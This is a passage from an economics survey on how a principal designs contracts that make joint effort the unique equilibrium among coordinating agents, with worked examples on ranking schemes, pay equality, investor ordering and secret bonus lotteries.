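If identical agents should get unequal bonuses, agents who differ in the right way should get equal ones. *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023) works out what that difference must be. In its model, agents have the same effort costs but can differ in how often they complete their tasks when they shirk.

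In a two-agent example, the first agent completes its task with probability 1/2 if it shirks and the second with probability 2/3. The first agent's effort is more valuable, so it goes first in the order. If the second shirks, the first agent's effort adds 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 to the chance of success, so it needs a bonus of 3. The second agent's effort also adds 1/3 if the first works, so it needs 3 as well. Under partial implementation the bonuses would have been 2 and 3. Uniqueness therefore costs an extra 1, which goes to the first agent and makes the two bonuses equal.

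For larger teams, let m be the amount by which effort raises an agent's chance of completing its own task, and order the agents from most to least productive. Hoffman and colleagues show that equal bonuses are optimal exactly when 1/m rises by 1 from each agent to the next. For example, a team with m values of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 satisfies this condition, and with a cost of 1 each member gets a bonus of 4.

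Greater inequality in productivity can therefore reduce inequality in pay. Two agents with m equal to 1/2 get 4 and 2. If the second agent's m falls to 1/3, both get 3. If it falls to 1/4, the more productive agent gets about 2.67 and the less productive one gets 4. The less productive agent needs a larger bonus because its effort matters less, while the other needs a smaller one because its colleague's shirking would do less harm.

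Hoffman and colleagues apply their model to the National Basketball Association, where players' base pay varies with their productivity but their playoff performance pay does not. Each player on the 2021–22 championship team received $371,233. Once the researchers choose a starting value and a scale, the condition for equal bonuses closely fits the median productivity of the players ranked first to fifteenth on their teams.

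This is suggestive at most. The productivity figures fall smoothly down the ranking, and a curve with two adjustable values can fit many such patterns. The model also assumes that a team needs all fifteen players to complete their tasks, which describes basketball poorly. A league might pay equal bonuses simply because its players consider them fair.

### What an equal-pay rule would cost

Many people would object to paying identical colleagues differently for the same work, and the principal can't answer that the better-paid agent contributes more. She pays that agent extra so that its colleague can be sure it will work. Drawing lots for the higher bonus would give both agents an equal chance of getting it, but their pay would still end up unequal.

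Suppose a rule requires equal bonuses and the contracts are public. Joint shirking remains an equilibrium under any common bonus below 4, so both agents must get 4 and the total rises from 6 to 8. If the project goes ahead, the rule wastes no effort and only transfers the additional 2 from the principal to the agent who would otherwise have received the lower bonus.

Requiring equal bonuses can also lead the principal to offer none. If success is worth 10 to her, unequal bonuses leave her with 4 and equal bonuses leave her with 2. Without bonuses, both agents shirk and she keeps 2.5 on average. Under the rule she therefore offers nothing, unless she is willing to offer each agent 2 and risk that both shirk. If she offers nothing, the agents get nothing instead of the 3 and 1 they would have kept under the unequal contract. In a project with ten tasks, the rule would raise the cost of guaranteeing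 that everyone works from 2,046 to 10,240. Private offers can reduce the cost of equal pay.

The objection may also matter in practice, if agents who resent unequal pay put in less effort. However, *Social Preferences and the Distribution of Rewards* (Soubeyran, Quérou and Gueye, 2022) finds that when agents with complementary tasks are both inequality-averse and altruistic, the optimal rewards are always more unequal than they would be for purely self-interested agents.

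## 2012 to 2025: whom to pay most when agents differ

When agents differ, a principal using a ranking scheme has to choose how to order them, and ten agents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. The cheapest order depends on how the agents affect each other and on what the principal can pay for.

### Comparing agents two at a time

A department store in a shopping mall brings customers to the small shops around it, but the small shops bring it few customers in return. In the working paper *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (2010, final version 2012), Bernstein and Winter study a principal whose agents care about who else takes part as well as how many do. In their model, taking part costs each agent the same amount c, and each agent gains a fixed benefit from each other participant, with these benefits adding up. A ranking scheme therefore pays the first agent c and each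 later agent c minus what it gains from those ahead of it.

For any two agents, the principal can deduct what the agent behind gains from the presence of the agent ahead, but not what the agent ahead gains from the one behind. She therefore saves more by putting i ahead of j if j gains more from i than i gains from j. Bernstein and Winter describe this as i winning a match against j. If there is an order in which every agent beats everyone behind it, that order costs the principal the least.

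Suppose a principal wants three firms to adopt a new technical standard. Adopting it costs each firm 20, and the firms gain the following amounts from each other's participation.

| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A gains** | – | 2 | 1 |
| **B gains** | 3 | – | 1 |
| **C gains** | 3 | 8 | – |

A beats both of the others, and B beats C. The cheapest order is therefore A, B, C, with payments of 20, 17 and 9, a total of 46. A comes first even though it brings the other firms benefits of only 6, while B brings them 10. Of B's 10, 8 go to C, and the principal deducts those 8 from C's payment whether A or B comes first. Putting B ahead of A would raise the total to 47, because the principal would deduct the 2 that A gains from B instead of the 3 that B gains from A.

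If the principal needed only partial implementation, she could deduct both benefits in every pair and would pay 42. The extra cost of uniqueness is the sum of the smaller benefit in each pair, here 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. It is zero if the benefits in each pair go only one way and, for a given total of benefits, highest if they are mutual. Bernstein and Winter conclude that a principal who can choose her participants should take this into account. Two firms that each gain 5 from the other cost her 5 more than a pair in which one firm gains 10 and the other gains nothing.

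The principal also gains nothing from a small increase in one of the smaller benefits. If A's gain from B rose from 2 to 2.9, the payments would stay the same and A would keep the increase. If it rose to 3.1, B would overtake A in the order, so A's payment would drop from 20 to 16.9 and B's would rise from 17 to 20. As in Winter's model of hidden action, a tiny difference between agents can cause a large difference in pay.

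Data on American malls fit this theory. Bernstein and Winter cite a 2005 study by Gould and co-authors, in which large "anchor" stores occupied over 58% of the space but paid 10% of the rent. A famous store may just be better at bargaining, however, so low rents do not prove that mall owners are guarding against coordination failure. The data more firmly support the model's assumption that a store's contract terms do not depend on which other stores move in. Bernstein and Winter report no sign of such terms in the data, which cover more than 2,500 stores in 35 malls.

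### When the comparisons form a cycle

Suppose A gains 5 from C instead of 1. C now beats A, but A still beats B and B still beats C, so any order puts at least one firm ahead of another that beats it.

Each such violation costs the principal the difference between the pair's two benefits. A beats B by 1, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 2, so the cheapest result to ignore is A's win over B. This gives the order B, C, A, with payments of 20, 12 and 13 and a total of 45. The total would be 46 if the principal ignored C's win over A instead, and 51 if it ignored B's win over C.

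In a larger group, the principal may have to ignore several results. Bernstein and Winter show that she should ignore the set with the smallest total margin among those whose removal leaves no cycles. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed the same method in 1785, with margins measured in votes, for elections where majorities prefer one candidate to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A similar problem arises in sports rankings, although the usual method there is to minimise the number of results that the ranking contradicts, whatever their margins.

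More than one order can be the cheapest. In one of Bernstein and Winter's examples, two orders of the same four agents both cost 58, but one agent receives 20 under the first and 10 under the second. The principal has no financial reason to prefer either order, while that agent has reason to prefer the first.

### Investors of different sizes

The pairwise method requires benefits to be additive. They aren't when a project needs a minimum amount of money, because the value of one investor's contribution then depends on how much the others have put in. *Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2020) studies this case.

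A firm has a project but does not know exactly how much capital it needs. Let F(x) be the probability that x units are enough. If the firm raises enough, the project goes ahead and returns the capital plus a fixed surplus. If not, the project does not go ahead and the firm still has what the investors put in. Each investor decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to give its capital to the firm or put it in a safe asset that earns a return of s. The firm promises investor i a return of rᵢ if the project goes ahead and kᵢ if it does not. Because the firm has no money of its own, kᵢ cannot be positive.

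To rule out every equilibrium in which somebody stays out, the firm again puts the investors in an order. Let Xᵢ be the capital of investor i and everyone ahead of it. Investor i must be willing to invest even if nobody behind it does, and the cheapest terms make it just willing:

rᵢ × F(Xᵢ) + kᵢ × (1 − F(Xᵢ)) = s.

Since success pays investors more than failure, each of them is even more willing to invest if those behind it do too.

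Many pairs of rᵢ and kᵢ satisfy this equation. Halac and colleagues find the cheapest by comparing what the firm and the investor each think of the risk. The firm expects everybody to invest. Investor i's terms have to allow for the possibility that everyone behind it stays out, which makes failure more likely. A promise to pay more after a failure is therefore worth more to the investor than it costs the firm, which can lower the return on success in exchange. The firm raises kᵢ as far as it can, to zero, so that investors get their capital back after a failure. The return on success is then

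rᵢ = s / F(Xᵢ).

Suppose the safe return is 10%, two investors have 1 and 2 units of capital, and the project succeeds with probability x/3 if they invest x units in total. If both invest, the project is certain to succeed, so offering each a 10% return makes joint investment an equilibrium at a cost of 0.3. For it to be the only equilibrium, one of them has to be willing to invest alone.

- If the larger investor comes first, its own 2 units give the project a 2/3 chance, so it needs 15%. The smaller one then needs 10%. The firm pays 2 × 15% + 1 × 10% = 0.4.
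- If the smaller investor comes first, its single unit gives the project only a 1/3 chance, so it needs 30%. The larger one then needs 10%. The firm pays 1 × 30% + 2 × 10% = 0.5.

The larger investor should come first in this case, and it gets a better return on each unit as a result. A large investment makes its own success more likely, so the investor needs a smaller premium for going first, but the firm has to pay that premium on more units.

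To see when the first effect wins, compare two neighbours in the order with a and b units, where a is larger, and let X be the capital of everyone ahead of them. Write T for X + a + b, and D(y) for the average amount by which 1/F falls per unit of capital between y and T. From the return formula, putting the larger investor ahead of the smaller one saves the firm

s × a × b × (D(X + b) − D(X + a)).

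The saving is positive if 1/F falls more steeply on average from X + b than from the later point X + a. This is true whenever 1/F is convex, meaning that it falls at a decreasing rate. The firm can then keep swapping neighbours, without ever raising the total, until the investors are ordered from largest to smallest. In the example, D(1) is 1 and D(2) is 0.5, so the saving is 10% × 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is the difference between the two totals above.

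Halac and colleagues show that 1/F is convex whenever the logarithm of F is concave, and that most common distributions, including the uniform, exponential and log-normal, meet this condition. The condition can fail if the amount needed is likely to be either very small or very large. Suppose that the project has a 50% chance of success with 1 unit, the same chance with 2, and is certain to succeed with 3. The larger investor's second unit now doesn't reduce its risk, so whoever goes first needs 20%. The firm pays 0.5 if the larger investor goes first and 0.4 if the smaller one does.

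With the original probabilities, the firm also pays less if the same 3 units of capital are more unevenly divided.

| Capital of the two investors | Returns on success | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 20% and 10% | 0.45 |
| 2 and 1 | 15% and 10% | 0.40 |
| 2.4 and 0.6 | 12.5% and 10% | 0.36 |
| 3 and none | 10% | 0.30 |

If the firm insists on a guarantee, a project with a surplus of 0.38 is therefore worth undertaking with investors who have 2.4 and 0.6 units of capital, but not with investors who have 2 and 1. The difference in returns shrinks as the investors' capital becomes more unequal, because a very large investor is little affected if the other stays out. Halac and colleagues prove that greater inequality lowers the firm's cost for any number of investors if 1/F is convex.

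Much of the extra cost comes from the firm's lack of money. If it could credibly promise both investors 10% even after a failure, each would invest regardless of what the other did. The project would then be certain to succeed, and making this the only equilibrium would cost 0.3, the same as partial implementation. Halac and colleagues find that a firm with some capital uses it to insure the small investors in this way, while the large ones bear risk and earn higher returns.

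They point to private equity, where large investors often get better terms than small ones. Their theory could explain this, but large investors may also get better terms because they have more bargaining power or because one big account is cheaper to run than ten small ones.

### Uniqueness for the price of risk dominance

Bernstein and Winter, like Halac and colleagues, assume the principal insists on a unique equilibrium. Chan asks how much she could save by relying on a less pessimistic prediction of what the agents will do. His answer applies to weighted potential games, where an agent's gain from changing its action is its weight times the change in a common function, the potential. In his benchmark, agents play the equilibrium with the highest potential. With two agents and two actions, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

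In the joint venture where joining costs an agent 2 if the other stays out and 1 if both join, each agent has a weight of 1. The potential is 0 if neither joins, −2 if one joins and −3 if both do, since joining costs the second agent only 1. A payment for joining adds its amount to the potential when the recipient joins. The potential is therefore higher when both join than when neither does only if the payments total more than 3, however the principal divides them.

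Paying each agent 1.5, which puts joining at the edge of risk dominance, comes to this total of 3, as do the ranking scheme's payments of 2 and 1. Once the principal pays enough for risk dominance, she can get a unique equilibrium for the same money by dividing it unequally. She may still want to pay each agent slightly more than 1.5 if she cares about fairness and is confident that agents choose risk-dominant actions.

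The result holds for larger groups when agents have equal weights and their actions are complementary. A ranking scheme compensates each agent for how much the potential falls when it acts after those ranked ahead of it. These falls add up to the difference in potential between nobody acting and everybody acting. No smaller total payment can make joint action the outcome with the highest potential, so no scheme designed only to do that is cheaper.

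If weights differ, a payment to an agent raises the potential by the payment divided by the agent's weight. The same payment therefore raises the potential more when it goes to an agent with a lower weight, and Chan shows that the cheapest scheme puts low-weight agents first. This scheme is also the cheapest way to make the intended outcome the only equilibrium.

The ranking scheme is therefore also optimal under any more pessimistic prediction, meaning one that gives the principal no higher payoff than the benchmark does, whatever contracts she offers. Under such a prediction, her other contracts earn her no more than they do under the benchmark, where the ranking scheme already matches or beats them. The ranking scheme earns her the same under both, because its outcome does not depend on how agents choose among equilibria. The same argument applies if she fears that agents will miscoordinate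 and fail to reach any equilibrium, provided that they avoid actions no reasonable belief could justify.

A more optimistic principal may do better with another contract, such as payments of 1 each in the joint venture. Chan constructs a game in which the ranking scheme is suboptimal under every equilibrium selection rule that is not more pessimistic than the benchmark. His result therefore cannot extend to more optimistic rules without further assumptions.

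The equality between the two costs depends on payments for observed actions. In the project with two tasks, where the principal pays only for success, working becomes risk dominant once each agent's bonus exceeds 8/3. The total at that threshold is about 5.33, less than the 6 needed for uniqueness. A bonus is worth more to an agent when success is more likely, so changing the bonuses also changes how strongly the agents' decisions depend on each other.

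### What the weights measure

In a network where each agent's benefit from a neighbour is its own valuation of the network multiplied by the neighbour's importance, Chan finds that an agent's weight is its valuation divided by its importance. The principal should therefore start with important agents who care little about the network. Bernstein and Winter's comparison gives the same order for any two neighbours, because i gains less from j than j gains from i exactly when i has the lower ratio. A weighted potential game cannot contain a cycle like the one among the three firms, because the weights would have to rise at every step around it. Chan's result does not apply to those firms, so the principal has to use Bernstein and Winter's method.

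In Chan's model, an agent's position in the network has no effect on its rank. An agent at the centre of a star benefits everyone else, which gives the principal a reason to favour it, but it also receives benefits from everyone else, and the two effects cancel out.

An agent's importance also does not matter when the agents affect a public good, which they all enjoy whether or not they accept the principal's offer. For any two agents, the extra effect of acting together is the same amount of the public good, so they differ only in how much they value it. Chan applies this to an employer who pays workers not to join a union. The employer should start with workers who would gain little from the union, such as the highly skilled, or with low earners, to whom a payment means more, regardless of how important they are to the union.

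Chan also allows some actions to be complements and others substitutes. For example, research firms might help their partners in the same city and compete with firms elsewhere. The principal still ranks firms by weight, but sets each firm's payment assuming that all its competitors accept, because their acceptance makes accepting less attractive to that firm.

### When the principal can pay but not charge

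Some agents would gain from a joint project even without a payment. A principal who can charge them may recover part of what she spends on others, but a government or an aid agency often cannot charge them. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, study a planner who can only subsidise.

The simplest case has two agents and a project that succeeds only if both invest. Suppose investing costs each agent 6, and success is worth 8 to A and 12 to B. A will invest only if it thinks B will invest with probability at least 6/8, and B will invest only if it thinks A will invest with probability at least 6/12. Joint investment is risk-dominant if these probabilities add up to no more than 1, but at present they add up to 1.25.

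A subsidy of 2 to A lowers its cost to 4 and its required probability to 1/2, which is just enough. The planner would need to give B a subsidy of 3 to achieve the same. She should therefore subsidise A, the agent who cares less about success, because each unit of subsidy affects its decision more. B is easier to motivate indirectly, through its expectation that A will invest.

If the planner cannot charge agents, uniqueness requires a subsidy of 6, so that one agent is willing to invest alone, while risk dominance requires only 2. This is consistent with Chan's result because Chan's principal can charge agents as well as pay them. She could pay A 6 and charge B 6 for investing, since B would still break even once it was sure that A would invest. Her net cost would be zero, and no scheme that makes joint investment risk-dominant has a lower net cost.

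Sákovics and Steiner extend the analysis to a large population whose members have slightly inaccurate private information about how much investment the project needs. The best agents to subsidize are again those whose investment greatly affects the total but who are insensitive to what others do. Department stores fit both descriptions, since they attract customers for the rest of the mall and their own sales per square foot are similar in malls of very different sizes.

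A planner with a small budget may have to settle for making success more likely. Sákovics and Steiner give the example of the International Monetary Fund, whose resources are small compared with the private investment it hopes to influence.

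## 2017 to 2024: private contracts and uncertain rank

The ranking schemes described so far rely on public offers. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (*American Economic Review*, 2021), Halac and colleagues study Winter's team problem with private offers. The principal draws all the bonuses by lottery. Each agent knows the odds of the lottery and its own bonus, but not its colleagues' bonuses.

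Halac and colleagues find that this uncertainty lets the principal guarantee joint work for less money, and that the cheapest way to do so pays identical agents the same. The cheapest scheme that makes joint work the only equilibrium therefore involves unequal pay for identical agents only if contracts must be public. Public contracts are unusual in practice, since firms rarely disclose what they pay each employee and many discourage or prohibit employees from telling one another.

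### From public bonuses to a lottery

In the project with two tasks, public bonuses of 4 and 2 total 6 and guarantee that A and B both work. Suppose the principal instead tosses a coin to decide whether A's bonus is 4 or 2 and tells only A the result. B's bonus is 8/3, and B knows that A's depends on a coin toss. As before, each bonus is slightly higher than stated.

If A's bonus is 4, A works whatever B does, so joint shirking is not an equilibrium. B therefore knows that A works at least half the time. B's effort adds 1/2 to the chance of success if A works and 1/4 if A shirks, so it adds at least 3/8 on average. With a bonus of 8/3, working raises B's expected pay by at least 1, which covers the cost of effort, so B works. If A's bonus is 2, A can follow this reasoning to conclude that B will work, and a bonus of 2 is enough for A to work when B does. The principal pays A an average of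 3 and B about 2.67, for a total of about 5.67.

She can save more by making A uncertain too. In the next scheme, she chooses one of three pairs of bonuses, each with probability 1/3.

| | A's bonus | B's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Draw 1** | 4 | 8/3 |
| **Draw 2** | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| **Draw 3** | 8/3 | 2 |

If A gets 4, A works whatever B does. If B gets 8/3, it thinks A is equally likely to have 4 or 8/3, so it expects A to work with probability at least 1/2, and B works too. If A gets 8/3, it thinks B is equally likely to have 8/3 or 2. Since B works with 8/3, A again expects B to work with probability at least 1/2, so A works. If B gets 2, it knows that A has 8/3 and will work, so B works. Both working is again the only equilibrium, and the average total is 5.56.

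The principal can make this chain as long as she likes. She picks a number k at random from 1 to m, then tosses a coin to decide which agent gets k and which gets k + 1. Each agent sees only its own number. The bonus is 4 for number 1, 2 for number m + 1, and 8/3 for every number in between.

The agent with number 1 works whatever its colleague does. An agent with number 2 thinks its colleague is equally likely to have 1 or 3. Because a colleague with 1 works, 8/3 is enough to make the agent with number 2 work too. An agent with number 3 then knows that a colleague with number 2 will work, and the same reasoning applies to each number up to m. The agent with number m + 1 knows that its colleague has m and will work, so it works for 2.

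The average total is 16/3 + 2/(3m). With m = 1, the agents know their ranks and the total is 6. It falls to 5.67 with m = 2 and 5.56 with m = 3. With m = 100, both agents get 8/3 in 98 of 100 draws, and the average total is 5.34. As m grows, the total approaches 5.33, or 8/3 for each agent.

The principal can approach this limit but not reach it. If she always paid both agents 8/3, joint shirking would again be an equilibrium, as it is under any common bonus below 4. The guarantee depends on the small chance that an agent gets 4, even though in most draws both agents can tell from their own numbers that neither did.

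Long chains also require a lot of reasoning from the agents. An agent with number 50 has to work through 49 earlier steps before it can rely on its colleague. A principal who doubts that her agents reason this far can use a shorter chain, since m = 2 already gives her half of the possible saving and m = 10 gives her nine tenths.

### Why ignorance of rank saves money

The general model allows any number of agents, with different costs of effort, provided that their efforts are strategic complements. The principal chooses a lottery over the possible orders of the agents. Agent i's bonus must be at least

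bᵢ = cᵢ / xᵢ,

where cᵢ is its cost of effort and xᵢ is the amount it expects its effort to add to the chance of success if everyone ahead of it works and everyone behind it shirks. An agent's expectation depends on what it knows about its place in the order.

Halac and colleagues prove that the principal should let the agents know only the odds of the lottery, not its result. The lowest total bonus she can approach is the minimum, over all lotteries, of the sum of cᵢ/xᵢ. This reduces her choice of bonuses and information to the choice of one lottery.

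The proof uses the fact that 1/x falls steeply when x is small and more gently when x is large. In the two-task project, an agent who knows it is first expects to add 1/4 and needs a bonus of 4, while an agent who knows it is second expects to add 1/2 and needs 2. If the principal tells an agent its rank, she therefore pays it 3 on average. If she doesn't, the agent expects to add 3/8 and needs only 2.67.

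The same holds for any information she might give. An agent's beliefs must on average match the true odds, and the average of a convex function such as 1/x is never less than the function's value at the average x. Telling agents about their ranks therefore never lowers the average bonus. The numbered draws complete the proof, because with a large m they keep agents almost entirely ignorant of their ranks under any lottery the principal chooses.

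Convexity also explains why identical agents get equal bonuses. The principal cannot make everyone believe that they are probably near the end of the order, because somebody has to go first. But if one of two identical agents is more pessimistic about rank than the other, the principal can make their odds more alike, which lowers the pessimist's bonus by more than it raises the optimist's. Doing this reduces her total bonus bill until the two bonuses are equal.

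The bonus of 8/3 is also the threshold at which working becomes risk dominant, because both calculations assume that an agent's colleague is equally likely to work or shirk. With private bonuses, making work the only equilibrium therefore costs barely more than making it risk dominant.

The saving disappears if the principal can pay for observed actions. In the joint venture where joining costs an agent 2 if it joins alone and 1 if both join, an agent that does not know its rank must be paid the average of these costs, 1.5. Paying both agents takes 3 in total, the same as public payments of 2 and 1. Secrecy makes the payments equal but does not lower the total, because the required payment is a simple average of costs and lacks the convexity that arises when the principal pays only for success.

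The advice to tell agents nothing can also fail if the project has several grades of success. In an example from Halac and colleagues with partial and full success, the principal does best to reward partial success if an agent is pessimistic about its colleague and full success if it is optimistic. An agent whose beliefs are near the point where the better reward changes is relatively expensive to motivate under either one, so the principal may prefer to give it some information to move its beliefs away from that point.

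### Private bonuses in larger teams

If N identical agents each consider every place in the order equally likely, an agent expects its effort to add the average of all N contributions. Write P(k) for the chance of success when k agents work. The N contributions add up to P(N) − P(0), so the average is (P(N) − P(0))/N. With a cost of effort of 1, each agent needs a bonus of N/(P(N) − P(0)), and the bonuses total

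N² / (P(N) − P(0)).

The figures in the private column below are arithmetic from this formula, for the project in which each shirker halves the chance of success.

| Number of agents | Joint work is an equilibrium | Only equilibrium, private equal bonuses | Only equilibrium, public unequal bonuses | Only equilibrium, public equal bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.33 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10.3 | 14 | 24 |
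| 5 | 10 | 25.8 | 62 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 100.1 | 2,046 | 10,240 |

Secrecy therefore removes most of the extra cost in a large, fragile project. Public contracts give the highest bonuses to the first agents in the order, but under secrecy no agent knows that it is one of them. The total cost depends only on the chance of success when everybody works and when nobody does. Paying ten agents costs almost the same as it would under Hatakeyama's cheapest technology, in which every agent adds a tenth to the chance of success.

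The total is still five times what a principal who trusted her agents to coordinate would pay. Secrecy also matters less when shirking does less harm to the project. If shirkers complete their tasks with probability 0.9, private bonuses for ten agents total about 154, compared with 168 for public bonuses and 100 for partial implementation.

A large team also needs a long chain of reasoning. Suppose the principal picks k at random from 1 to m and gives ten agents the numbers from k to k + 9 in random order. The agent with number 1 needs a bonus of 1,024 and the agent with number 2 about 683, while most numbers carry a bonus of about 10. The total averages 164 when m = 100 and 107 when m = 1,000. With m = 1,000, the agents get the ten lowest numbers in one draw in a thousand, and the principal then pays about 2,800, more than the public scheme would ever cost.

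The principal's saving comes out of the agents' pay. In the team of two, the agents keep 4 between them after the cost of effort under public bonuses and about 3.33 under private ones. Agents who dislike risk may still prefer the private scheme to a public one in which they draw lots for the higher bonus. Halac and colleagues note that equal bonuses can make these agents better off as a group by avoiding the unequal pay of the public scheme.

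### Agents with different costs

Public ranking schemes can pay nearly identical agents very different amounts. Under private contracts, small differences between agents change their bonuses only slightly.

Suppose A's cost of effort in the two-task project is 1 and B's is 1.21. With public contracts, the principal puts A first and offers bonuses of 4 to A and 2.42 to B, for a total of 6.42. With private contracts, the agents' expected contributions must add up to 3/4, because the first agent adds 1/4 and the second adds 1/2. The total bonus is lowest when these contributions are proportional to the square roots of the costs, here 1 and 1.1, so the principal puts B second with probability 4/7. A then needs a bonus of 2.80 and B needs 3.08, for a total of 5.88.

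B is harder to motivate, so the principal gives it better reason to expect that its colleague will work. Its bonus is higher than A's but a smaller multiple of its cost. Halac and colleagues prove that both comparisons hold, at least weakly, in any team where the chance of success depends only on how many agents work. They also prove that an agent's bonus always rises with its own cost. With public contracts, an agent whose cost rises can instead move down the order and receive a lower bonus.

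If B's cost is four times A's, the best lottery always puts A first. The bonuses are then 4 and 8, as they would be under public contracts, so keeping the contracts private no longer saves money. This suggests a firm with several levels, in which employees of similar skill share a level and don't know their relative ranks, but do know that much more skilled employees rank above them. Employees at the higher level work regardless of what those below them do.

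### If agents compare their contracts

The private scheme works only if agents cannot learn one another's bonuses. In the three-draw lottery, one draw in three gives both agents a bonus of 8/3. If they show each other their contracts before choosing whether to work, each learns that the other does not have a bonus of 4, and joint shirking is an equilibrium again.

Both agents might be better off keeping their contracts to themselves, since each gets 5/3 if both work at 8/3 and only 2/3 if both shirk. But refusing to show a contract doesn't help if the colleague assumes the worst about an agent who refuses. Halac and colleagues use this assumption to construct an equilibrium in which everybody discloses and the principal does no better than under public contracts. The existence of one such equilibrium means the principal can't guarantee a better result. Their argument covers teams in which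 only the number of workers matters, and it requires that agents can prove what their contracts contain.

An unsupported claim is less of a threat to the scheme, because an agent wants its colleague to work whatever its own bonus is, and so would always like to claim that it has been promised 4. Secrecy is harder to maintain when agents routinely share messages or can read each other's files. *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2025) avoids the need for secrecy by letting public messages determine the bonuses.

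Halac and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why firms forbid talk about salaries. A more familiar explanation is that workers bargain harder when they know what others earn. They reply that secrecy is valuable in their model even though the firm already has all the bargaining power. But the model also requires workers to know the odds of the lottery, and firms that keep individual pay secret seldom publish such odds. If workers don't know the odds, secrecy gives them no particular reason to think that their colleagues will work.

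The theory complicates the case for rules that make firms disclose pay. If a firm pays workers unequally to guarantee their effort, disclosure could make pay less equal by forcing the firm back to a public ranking. Halac and colleagues accept that transparency might reduce pay inequality that has other causes, such as prejudice.

### If the principal cannot commit

A secret lottery lets the principal cheat. She could tell each agent that it has number m + 1 and offer it 2. Each would conclude that the other has number m and will work, so both would work, and she would pay 4 instead of 5.33. Neither agent could detect this from its own contract.

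If the agents expect her to cheat, however, an agent who gets a bonus of 2 learns nothing reassuring about the other. The situation is then the same as with two bonuses of 2, where joint shirking is an equilibrium. The principal therefore has to commit to the lottery, for example by having someone the agents trust conduct the draw. Repetition could also help. With m = 100, an honest lottery gives an agent a bonus of 2 only once in 200 projects on average, so an agent who kept getting 2 would become suspicious.

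Miklós-Thal and Shaffer found in 2017 that divide-and-conquer strategies do not work when offers are private. The main difference from this model is that their principal makes individual offers without committing to a known lottery. Their agents also do not change their beliefs about the other offers when they receive an unexpected one.

The joint venture shows why divide and conquer fails under these assumptions. If the agents expect the principal to offer A 2 and B 1, she can secretly offer A slightly more than 1 instead. A still believes that B has received 1 and will join, and A's cost of joining alongside B is 1, so it accepts. The principal saves almost 1, and B never finds out. She would therefore always want to depart from offers of 2 and 1, so they cannot be an equilibrium.

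Private contracts thus help a principal who can commit to a lottery that the agents understand. Without that commitment, private offers remove the assurance that a high public offer to one agent would have given the others. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer apply their finding to adopting new technologies, forming unions, settling lawsuits and licensing inputs, where a principal may well negotiate separately with each party.

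### When agents do not know their own bonus

In the schemes so far, every agent knows its own bonus before deciding whether to work. Halac and colleagues show that if the principal can also hide each agent's own bonus from it until it decides, guaranteeing a unique equilibrium costs almost nothing extra.

In the two-task project, she could independently give each agent a red card with probability 1/100 and a white card otherwise. Each agent sees only its own card. A red card carries a bonus of 4, so its holder works whatever the colleague does. A white card carries a bonus of 200 if the colleague's card is red and nothing if it is white.

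The holder of a white card gets no bonus when both cards are white, so its effort matters only when its colleague has a red card. The colleague then works, so the holder's own effort adds 1/2 to the chance of getting 200, which is worth 100. This case arises one time in a hundred, so the expected gain from effort is 1, equal to the cost. Slightly higher bonuses therefore make joint work the only equilibrium. Each agent gets 2.02 on average, for a total of 4.04, barely more than the 4 needed for partial implementation. As red cards become rarer, the total approaches 4.

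The principal must be able to pay 200 for a project that may be worth 12 to her, and the agents must believe that she will. Risk-averse agents would also value such an unlikely prize at less than its average. Halac and colleagues say this form of secrecy may be unrealistic, since employees normally know the terms of their own employment, but is conceivable where bonuses are discretionary.

### Agents with private information

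In the team problem, the principal knows the agents' costs and everybody knows how the chance of success depends on effort. *Addressing Strategic Uncertainty with Incentives and Information* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2022) adds uncertainty about an outside circumstance that affects the agents' payoffs, such as how promising the project is. The principal can now decide what to tell each agent about this circumstance as well as about the other contracts. She first chooses the odds of each ranking for every possible circumstance. Then, still taking one agent at a time, she decides how much each should learn about the ranking and the circumstance.

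The problem is harder when the agents know something that the principal does not. *Pricing for Coordination*, a 2024 paper by Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, is about a seller whose product is worth more to each buyer when more people buy it. Buyers differ in how much they like the product, and the seller cannot see their tastes. If she could, she would rank the buyers, offer each a price they would accept even if only those ranked ahead of them bought, and sell to everyone. Because she cannot, she does not know which buyers a given price will persuade, so she cannot control the order in which they become willing to buy.

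A seller who could choose the equilibrium would always charge a single price. In the earlier example, where a buyer's valuation is the buyer's taste multiplied by the share of the population that buys, this price was 0.22 and about two thirds of the population bought. If the seller fears the worst equilibrium, a single positive price earns her nothing.

She therefore offers different prices to buyers who look the same to her. In the example, 56% of buyers get prices spread evenly between 0 and 0.28, and the other 44% get a price of 0.28. Suppose everybody expects only 10% of the population to buy. A buyer's valuation is then between 0 and 0.1, so only the 20% of buyers with prices below 0.1 might buy. Half of them value the product above their price, and they make up exactly 10% of the population. If the seller lowers every price slightly, more than 10% buy, so the expectation of 10% cannot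 be correct. The same is true of every expectation below the intended share of 72%.

A seller who guards against the worst case thus sells to more people and charges a higher top price, but she earns less because so many buyers pay low prices. By these figures, her revenue per member of the population is about 0.133, compared with 0.148 if she could choose the equilibrium, so the guarantee costs her about a tenth of her revenue.

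When buyers care more about how many others buy, the seller reaches a larger share of the population and offers fewer low prices. If some groups care more than others do, she builds demand from those who care least, since they need the least assurance that others will buy. Private contracts led the principal in the team problem to treat identical agents equally, but this seller charges different prices to buyers she cannot tell apart.

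## Cheaper routes: conditional payments, messages and uncertain payoffs

The contracts described so far pay an agent either for its own action or for the success of the whole project. Much of the extra cost of uniqueness comes from this restriction. An agent hesitates to act because it would lose out if the others didn't, and the principal can protect it only by raising its pay in every case, even when everybody acts. If its pay could also depend on what the others did, she could promise extra pay only for when they don't act, and would rarely have to pay it.

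### Payments that depend on the other agents

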